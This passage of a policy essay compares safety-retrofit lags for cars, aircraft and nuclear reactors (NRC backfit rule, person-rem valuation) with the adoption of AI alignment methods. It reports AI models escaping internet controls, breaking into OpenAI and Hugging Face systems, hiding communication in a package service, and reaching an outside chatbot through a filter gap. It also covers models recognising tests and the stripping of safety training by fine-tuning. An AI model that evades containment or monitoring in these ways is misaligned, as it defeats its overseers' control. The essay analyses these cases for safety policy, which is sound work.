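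Changes in data and method may account for the rest. The date is also sensitive to small errors, because the share of vehicles with stability control should rise by an average of only 1.4 percentage points a year from 2023 to 2034. Misjudging the share of old cars by a few percentage points can therefore move the date by several years. The institute found that small changes in the scrapping rate had little effect on its forecasts, which is another reason to doubt that longer vehicle lives explain the whole slip.

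Getting a safety device from 95 percent of cars to nearly 100 percent takes another decade or more, because a few owners hardly ever replace their cars. But people drive new cars more than old ones, so the share of journeys made with the device is higher than the share of cars that have it.

Putting a feature in every new car early can still save many years. In 2012 the institute expected collision warning to reach 95 percent in 2049 if nothing changed, or in 2034 if every new car had it from 2013. After the carmakers' commitment, it forecast 2044 for systems that warn or brake. The gain is at least five years, because the newer forecast, unlike the older one, excludes cars whose buyers did not order the option.

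### Why few cars get retrofits

Most retrofits to cars would be poor value even if NHTSA had the power to require them. Stability control needs a hydraulic unit and software tuned to each model's weight and suspension, and garages would have to take cars apart one at a time to install it. A retrofitted device would also protect people for less time, perhaps six years in an older car instead of 18 in a new one, so each year of protection would cost three times as much even if installation cost no more.

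Retrofitting cars would require millions of owners to bring them in. Many don't do so even when the repair is free and the danger is known, as the Takata recall showed.

Retrofits are more practical for trucks. From December 1993, NHTSA required reflective tape on new heavy trailers so that other drivers could see them at night. In 1999, US trucking regulators ordered companies to add reflective material to older trailers by June 2001. A 2007 European directive gave owners of many heavy trucks already on the road until March 2009 to add mirrors that reduce the blind spot. Tape and mirrors are cheap and need no redesign, and most owners were businesses whose vehicles inspectors already checked.

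### How the FAA reaches existing aircraft

The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. Affected aircraft may then operate only as the directive allows. In an emergency, the FAA can issue a directive in a day. On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day, the FAA grounded about 171 similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them.

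Most directives are slower. The FAA usually proposes them for comment and sets a deadline in flight hours, landings or calendar time, so that airlines can do the work during scheduled maintenance. An owner can propose another way to fix the problem if it is equally safe.

The FAA adds new capabilities to aircraft that meet their original design by changing the rules for operating them. It did this for ADS-B Out, which broadcasts an aircraft's position. The FAA proposed the requirement in October 2007 and issued it in May 2010, with a deadline of January 1, 2020. After the deadline, aircraft of any age generally needed the equipment to fly above 10,000 feet or near the busiest airports.

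Waiting for turnover would have taken far too long for small aircraft. Owners keep them for many decades, and each year's new aircraft amount to about 1 percent or less of those in use. At 1 percent, replacing them all would take a century even if owners always scrapped the oldest first. The retrofit took less than ten years, which was still a long time for equipment that already existed. The FAA offered $500 rebates to up to 20,000 owners of small aircraft to encourage them to install the equipment before the last-minute rush.

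This deadline had exceptions. Airlines whose older satellite receivers were not accurate enough could get until the end of 2024 to replace them. Aircraft that stay outside the airspace covered by the rule do not need the equipment, and neither do most gliders and balloons. The rule therefore made ADS-B Out nearly universal where traffic is heavy, but not in every registered aircraft.

Retrofits suit airlines better than car owners because airlines already take their aircraft apart for inspection at regular intervals, and their mechanics must record the work. Airlines can also spread the cost of retrofitting a large aircraft over many years and passengers. Fewer of both remain as an aircraft approaches retirement, which is why the FAA dropped part of its wind shear rule for older jets.

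### The NRC's backfit rule

The NRC could, in principle, order changes at existing reactors as freely as the FAA does with aircraft, but it has limited itself through the backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109. A *backfit* is a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new requirement or from the NRC staff's new interpretation of an old one.

The Atomic Energy Commission adopted a first version of the backfit rule in 1970 but rarely applied it formally. The NRC adopted a much stricter version in 1985, after the many changes that followed Three Mile Island. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued because the new rule seemed to let the NRC weigh cost against any safety improvement.

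In August 1987, in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, a federal appeals court struck down the 1985 backfit rule. It held that the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to ensure adequate protection of the public whatever the cost, and allows the agency to consider cost only when it requires more than adequate protection. The 1985 rule did not clearly separate these two cases. The NRC issued a revised version in June 1988, two weeks before the blackout rule, and the court upheld it in 1989.

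Under the revised rule, the NRC does not have to justify the cost of a change in three situations:

- The plant does not comply with its licence, the NRC's existing rules or the owner's written commitments.
- The change is necessary for adequate protection.
- The NRC is defining or redefining what counts as adequate protection.

For any other backfit, the agency must show that the change would bring a "substantial increase in the overall protection" of the public and that the gain justifies the cost. It must consider nine factors, including the change in accident risk, workers' radiation exposure, the cost of shutting down the plant for the work, and whether the backfit would make the plant more complicated. Under NRC guidance, a reduction in core damage frequency of at least one in 100,000 per reactor-year is generally large enough for the agency to examine the costs. The blackout rule's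 expected reduction was 2.6 times that.

Because the NRC can skip the cost test under these exceptions, it and plant owners sometimes dispute whether one applies. In 2015 the NRC's staff told Exelon that the safety analysis for certain valves at its Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois did not comply with the rules, although the agency had approved the analysis years earlier. Exelon appealed, and in 2016 the NRC's top staff official reversed the decision because the earlier reviewers had applied the standards accepted at the time. The compliance exception covers an overlooked fact or a missed requirement, but not a later change in the NRC's view of what compliance means.

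### The price of a person-rem

Whether a backfit passes the cost test depends partly on the dollar value the NRC places on avoiding one person-rem of radiation. The agency calculates this figure by multiplying the value it places on preventing one death by the estimated health risk from one rem. The current figure is about $5,200, based on $9 million per death prevented and a risk of 0.00058 per rem.

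| Year | Value of a person-rem | In 2014 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $1,000 | $4,400 |
| 1988 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 1995 | $2,000 | $3,100 |
| 2022 | $5,200 (in 2014 dollars) | $5,200 |

The last column adjusts for consumer prices. The NRC left the value at $1,000 for 20 years, while inflation cut its purchasing power by about two-thirds. The test therefore became harder to pass every year, although no one had decided that safety mattered less. The 1995 increase made up only part of the loss, but the agency also began counting property damage outside the plant separately instead of treating it as part of the $1,000.

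Suppose a modification costs $3 million at one reactor and prevents two core-damage accidents per 100,000 years. The reactor has 20 years left, and an accident would expose people to 2 million person-rem. The expected dose avoided is

20 × 0.00002 × 2,000,000 = 800 person-rem

Leaving aside discounting and other savings, the benefit is $1.6 million at $2,000 per person-rem, so the modification fails. At $5,200, the benefit is about $4.2 million and the modification passes. If the reactor had only ten years left, the benefit at that rate would be about $2.1 million and the modification would fail again. As with an old car, the case for a retrofit weakens as the plant nears the end of its life.

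### Does the backfit rule help or hurt safety?

Owners want stable rules because they borrow and plan for decades, and a change that requires a long shutdown can cost far more than the equipment itself. Experience after Three Mile Island also supports a cost test. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) writes that licensees felt the detailed requirements of that period distracted them from more significant safety issues. A cost test makes it harder for the NRC to impose many changes of very unequal value.

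Retrofits can also cause harm, because a badly chosen modification could expose workers to more radiation than it would spare the public. Workers doing maintenance and modifications at US reactors received more than 50,000 person-rem a year in the early 1980s, partly because of the changes ordered after Three Mile Island. Three years at that rate add up to more than the blackout rule was expected to spare the public over 25 years. The cost of meeting the same requirement can also differ more than tenfold between plants, as Rubin expected for the blackout rule.

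The main argument against the backfit rule is that it lets old plants remain below the standards for new ones. In 1992 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided not to apply its 1971 general design criteria to plants with construction permits older than the criteria. Its staff had reviewed those plants individually and considered them safe enough. One of them is Point Beach in Wisconsin, which started up in 1970. The *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* records that the NRC renewed the plant's licences for a second time in September 2025. Its two reactors can now run until 2050 and 2053. When the NRC renews a licence, it checks how the owner will manage ageing parts but does not generally require the plant to meet current design standards.

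The cost test can also lead the NRC to reject protection that other countries require. By the end of 1988, Sweden had fitted its reactors with filters that trap most of the radioactive material if operators have to release steam from the containment in an accident. After Fukushima, the NRC's staff recommended filters for 31 American boiling-water reactors, at about $15 million each. Their calculations did not show that the benefits justified the cost, so they relied on benefits that are hard to express in money, such as having a backup in case other defences fail. In March 2013 the commissioners chose stronger vents without filters, and in 2015 they abandoned work on a filtering rule.

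Comparing cost with benefit is sound, but the NRC has often lacked good enough numbers for the test. A fixed dollar value weakened the test for 20 years, and the blackout rule showed that estimates of both cost and accident damage can be badly wrong. The agency bears the burden of proof, so when nobody can estimate a risk well, the old design usually stays in use.

### What the 2025–2026 overhaul has changed

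In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to rewrite its rules. Martucci (2026), in *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table*, counts several dozen rulemakings since then and reports an end-of-2026 deadline for the reforms. As of early December 2026, the agency had not issued a final change to the backfit rule, so the tests adopted in 1988 still applied.

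In September 2026 the NRC proposed a 339-page rule that covers both existing plants and new applicants. One of the rule's aims is to update how the agency sets new or revised requirements for existing facilities (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). It would also ease earthquake design requirements where the risk is lower and reduce routine reporting.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is behind schedule. In February, its *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) gave November 23, 2026, as the date for the final rule. By September the date had moved to March 31, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). A separate proposal from July would protect reactors still under construction. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, Executive Order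 14300 directed the agency to strictly limit design changes once construction has begun. That rule is due in final form in February 2027.

The changes so far mostly concern new reactors. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) calls this the first major change to the reactor regulations completed under the order. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that in November the agency announced it would narrow the work of its independent safety committee to novel and safety-significant issues.

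Another change would narrow the gap between old and new plants by requiring less of new ones. Since 2009, designers of new reactors have had to assess what would happen if a large airliner hit the plant, a requirement that never applied to reactors already operating. In December 2025 the NRC recommended letting this requirement expire, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*.

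For existing plants, the NRC has so far changed its practice more than its rules. In May 2025 it revised its inspection guidance to spend less effort on issues of very low safety significance. It also had no generic safety issues under review between April and September 2025. That may mean operating reactors have few shared weaknesses left, or that the NRC is looking for them less actively.

The overhaul could also affect backfits through the radiation rules. The executive order directed the NRC to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose carries some risk of cancer. In July 2026 the agency proposed to stop requiring plants to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable below the legal limits. NRC chairman Ho Nieh expects little change at operating reactors, which have long had procedures for keeping doses low, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA,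 reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. But if the agency also adopted a lower estimate of the risk from small doses, the dollar value of avoiding a person-rem would fall in proportion. Fewer backfits would then pass the cost test, even if the NRC left the backfit rule unchanged.

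## How far the comparison holds for AI alignment research

Replacing old equipment is the slowest stage for cars, but it takes almost no time for AI systems. The earlier stages may not be much shorter for AI. Cars, airliners and reactors are a good guide to those earlier stages only if alignment research resembles safety engineering in the ways that cause delay.

### The case for the comparison

Like a safety device, an alignment method protects people only after a firm adopts it and pays for it. The comparison is closer because the adopters are a few known companies, those that train the most capable models, and they want proof that a method works before they pay for it. Governments may also not require the method for years, or until something has gone wrong.

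Published comparisons with aviation and nuclear power recommend specific practices, though they don't seem to make this argument. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes the documentation and outside validation of flight software as a model for AI. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers manage risks before the final training run, when the work is less of a burden. Some proposals covered in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* would require developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below set limits.

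This argument is most open to dispute on cost. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* argues that alignment could become a competitive advantage once it makes AI systems perform better and more reliably. Its example is the F-16 fighter, whose designers accepted a constraint that seemed idealistic but made the aircraft better in combat. If the paper is right, companies will adopt some alignment methods much faster than carmakers adopted airbags.

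The delay before a rule could be longer for AI than for the older industries, because AI regulation is less developed. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that governments commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and that outside inspectors check compliance. AI companies mainly govern themselves. NHTSA was able to issue its stability control rule within about two years of an order from Congress because it already had the staff, test methods and legal powers. Many governments would first have to create these for AI.

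### Practices that may not transfer

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has called the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" of people who worry about AI catastrophe. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that could do what the most capable people do.

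Byrnes used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a spacecraft that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each device had to do and under what conditions. They could predict its performance from the properties of its parts, and they compared those predictions with measurements from many tests.

Byrnes argues that nobody could specify in advance the behaviour of an AI that founds and runs a company by itself, because its value would lie in doing things that nobody has thought of. A long list of prohibitions wouldn't solve the problem, because a capable system could find loopholes in the wording, and nobody knows how to make one reliably follow the spirit of the list. Byrnes still considers rigorous engineering the bare minimum for a system that must work the first time, and thinks the field is nowhere near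 it.

One commenter replied that engineers could still make AI very reliable at narrow tasks. Byrnes answered that a car can be 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. Another commenter said that a data centre full of AI systems would allow for redundancy, since the whole group could keep working if a few systems were faulty. Redundancy works only if the systems fail for different reasons. Copies of one model share its faults, as four devices at the Turkey Point reactor plant shared a software defect.

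This objection limits what we can predict from the histories. Bosch's engineers could define success simply, as a car that goes where the driver steers, and they still needed 12 years to bring stability control to market. The histories are a poor guide to how long it takes to find a remedy when nobody can define success. They are more useful for a method that already works on current models, because most of the remaining delay comes from proving the method and getting it adopted.

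### Lags that AI companies have already produced

The clearest case is training on human preferences. People compare two outputs from a model and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers use those predictions to train the first. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that this worked for video games and simulated robots. In September 2020, OpenAI reported that a language model trained this way wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones.

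In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning Language Models to Follow Instructions* announced that models trained on human preferences were the default for developers using its paid service. Customers had been testing them for more than a year. The method therefore took over three years to get from the first paper to good evidence that it worked on language, less than five months more to reach the first customers, and at least another year to become the default. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. By July 2023, six years after the first paper, Anthropic and Meta had also released chat models trained on human preferences.

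As with stability control, the length of the lag depends on the starting date. Researchers had trained simple software with human feedback since at least 2009, and counting from then to January 2022 would more than double the lag.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* separated the activity inside a small language model into thousands of patterns, many of which people could understand, such as one that responded to Arabic script. Anthropic first included interpretability-based tests in a pre-release assessment in September 2025, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed patterns linked to the model's recognition that it was being tested, it misbehaved more often in some cases.

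Some safeguards have moved from research to use even faster. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a weaker model could read the reasoning a stronger model wrote while working and catch that model cheating. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it was expanding this kind of monitoring.

| Method | Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
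| Training on human preferences | Paper, June 2017 | OpenAI's default for developers, January 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
| The same | Paper, June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5 years 5 months |
| Interpretability by separating patterns | Paper, October 2023 | Anthropic's pre-release assessment, September 2025 | 2 years |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Paper, March 2025 | OpenAI's expansion, August 2026 | 1 year 5 months |

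These lags are much shorter than those for cars, but they probably make adoption look easier than it is. In the last two cases, the company that did the research also put it to use, so nobody had to persuade an outsider. Training on human preferences also made the product better. OpenAI's testers preferred a model trained this way to one more than 100 times its size. It would be harder to get companies to adopt a method that only adds cost. The table also leaves out methods that no company has adopted yet, whose lags are still growing.

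### Proof when a model can recognise a test

AI developers can test their systems far more often than airlines can observe accidents. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of tasks, testers need about 3 / *p* tasks for a 95 percent chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. If it misbehaves in one task out of 10,000, they need about 30,000 tests, which a company can run automatically.

The number rises if the model can recognise tests and behaves well in them. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, the number needed is

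*n* ≈ 3 / [*p* × (1 − *r*)]

With *r* at 0.9, testers need 300,000 tasks instead of 30,000. If the model recognises every test, no number is enough.

Testers don't know *r*, the share of tests a model recognises. In Anthropic's assessment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test in about 13 percent of automated test conversations. If those were the only tests it recognised, the number of tests needed would rise only from 30,000 to about 34,500. But a model may recognise a test without remarking on it, which is why Anthropic's attempt to suppress the recognition itself was valuable.

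Proof that a safety method works is hardest to get for systems that do not exist yet. NHTSA could study crash records for cars that already had stability control, but nobody can collect similar records for AI more capable than any built so far. Gradual progress helps, because researchers can try a method on each generation of models before building the next. Byrnes doubts that this is enough, since no safe test would resemble a world in which millions of very capable systems act on their own.

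### Adoption, rules and replacement

AI has only a few leading developers, so a safety method can spread quickly without a rule requiring it. The 20 carmakers that promised automatic braking showed that a small industry can keep a voluntary commitment. However, *technical ai safety research plausibly increases p doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that cautious AI companies will adopt more outside standards than reckless ones.

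Full adoption matters more for AI than for cars. A car without stability control mainly endangers the people in and around it, so it is reasonable to measure the lag until 95 percent of cars have it. If one careless AI developer could cause a worldwide disaster, the lag should be measured until every developer has adopted the safety measure, which may never happen if adoption is voluntary.

*The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (Hunt, 2020) studied how competitive pressure affected AI in aviation and found little evidence of a race to the bottom in safety standards. But aircraft makers answer to strict regulators, so the finding may not apply to AI companies.

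A rule that requires only a software change should be quick to carry out. Rules about how people work can take longer. US airlines had more than two years to train their crews in teamwork, and an AI company may also need time to reorganise its research or hire reviewers.

AI differs most from these industries in how quickly a faulty product can be replaced. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. It began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its post *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*. By contrast, millions of cars still have Takata's dangerous airbag inflators years after the recall.

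Users can slow down even this kind of replacement. OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT in August 2025, but complaints led the company to restore it for paying users within days. It stayed until February 2026.

The main exception is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can undo the safety work. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed most of the safety training from one of Meta's models for less than $200. A safeguard invented later will reach existing copies only if their owners add it, though old copies may matter less as newer models overtake them.

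Replacing models quickly also does not help if a model is dangerous before its release. OpenAI's most serious known incident, in July 2026, mainly involved a research model that it did not plan to release. A safeguard against such incidents has to be in place before training or testing starts.

### What OpenAI changed after its incidents

During an internal cybersecurity test that July, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models had used an internal software package service both as a message board and as a route to the internet. On July 4 the service became unstable and stopped, and OpenAI began its security response the next day, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

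OpenAI then made a series of changes:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI discloses a two-week halt to some training and a hold on its largest planned run |
| September 16 | It introduces a procedure for disclosing incidents, within 6 or 12 business days in simpler cases |
| September 20 | An agent in training reaches the internet |
| September 28 | OpenAI publishes guidelines for safety cases |
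| October 1 | It ends a second pause in training and evaluation |
| November 16 | It names four outside organisations that will assess its models and safeguards |
| November 18 | It describes its new safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* |

The agent in the September incident was working on a search task and was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started to review it three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the run.

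OpenAI dates the second pause from September 20, but at first the company stopped only the affected run. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI widened the pause on September 25, hours after disclosing other incidents involving federal websites.

OpenAI had already made a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says British nuclear regulation formally introduced the technique in 1965. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's case assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption was correct. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it will be hard to make such arguments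 as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

By November, OpenAI was training its most advanced models without live internet access and using teams of its own models to test the barriers. If a model reaches the internet, the system now pauses the work automatically. The automatic pause should help more than the new ability to stop a model within 35 seconds of an order, because in September the company took hours to stop the run after detecting the problem. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

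Much of this fits the pattern of known safety measures being adopted only after an accident. There were earlier warnings, when models uploaded files to public websites without permission in October 2025 and January 2026. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both missing controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected.

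The July accident was one reason for the August changes, but OpenAI also cited preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the highest level of cyberattack ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI acted on this forecast of danger before the model had caused a disaster.

OpenAI described its main new safeguards four and a half months after the July incident. This is closer to Mercedes making stability control standard on the A-Class after the moose test than to an FAA rule, because OpenAI changed its own practice and other AI developers do not have to follow. Fried and Sabin quote Chen as saying that the industry has no common framework for disclosing incidents. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the company's own incidents as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. Like the carmakers that already fitted stability control,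 OpenAI would have little to lose from such standards.

### Accidents that cannot be undone

OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot", and the damage was limited. Learning from accidents works only if people can recover from them. Aviation could learn from mid-air collisions such as those of 1956, 1978 and 1986 because the harm from each was local. Byrnes warns that there may be no second chance once capable AI systems are spreading on their own and can entrench their power.

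If each serious accident has a chance *q* of being irreversible, the chance of recovering from *k* of them is

*P* = (1 − *q*)^*k*

Suppose *q*, the chance of not recovering from an accident, is 0.2. If one accident is enough to bring a remedy into general use, the chance of recovering is 80 percent. If it takes three, as it did for collision avoidance, the chance of recovering from all three is 51 percent. Nobody knows the real value of *q*, but waiting for repeated accidents is much riskier if even a few of them could be impossible to recover from.

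Minor incidents are therefore especially valuable as evidence. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) lists investigating near misses among the core methods of reliability engineering. OpenAI's disclosure procedure could serve the same purpose, as long as its reports reach other companies, unlike the warning from the Davis-Besse reactor, which never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

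### Laws that came before a disaster

Three US states have passed laws on the most advanced AI without waiting for an accident on the scale of an airliner crash. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) is the source for the New York and California details below, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) is the source for the audit requirement.

| State | In force | Main requirements for large developers |
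|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

California's law is the clearest exception to the accident pattern because it was in force six months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Illinois's law is a less certain exception because the governor signed it in July 2026, the month of the break-in, although legislators must have started work on it earlier.

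California's law also came soon after companies began the practice it requires. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first major policy linking a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. Other developers followed, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that such policies include conditions for halting development. California made publishing a safety framework compulsory two years and three months after Anthropic's policy, compared with the 12 years between the first sale of stability control and a US rule on it.

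The comparison makes AI regulation look better than it is, however, because publishing a framework costs much less than fitting new equipment to every car, and the framework leaves companies to choose most of their own safeguards. *Unsafe at any AUC* lists symbolic compliance and easily gamed standards among the hazards that AI could inherit from other industries.

Disclosure laws can come early partly because regulators do not need to know which safeguards work. None of the three state laws specifically requires developers to train models without internet access, the main safeguard OpenAI adopted after its incidents. On May 28, five weeks before it began responding to the break-in, OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices matched California's law (OpenAI, 2026).
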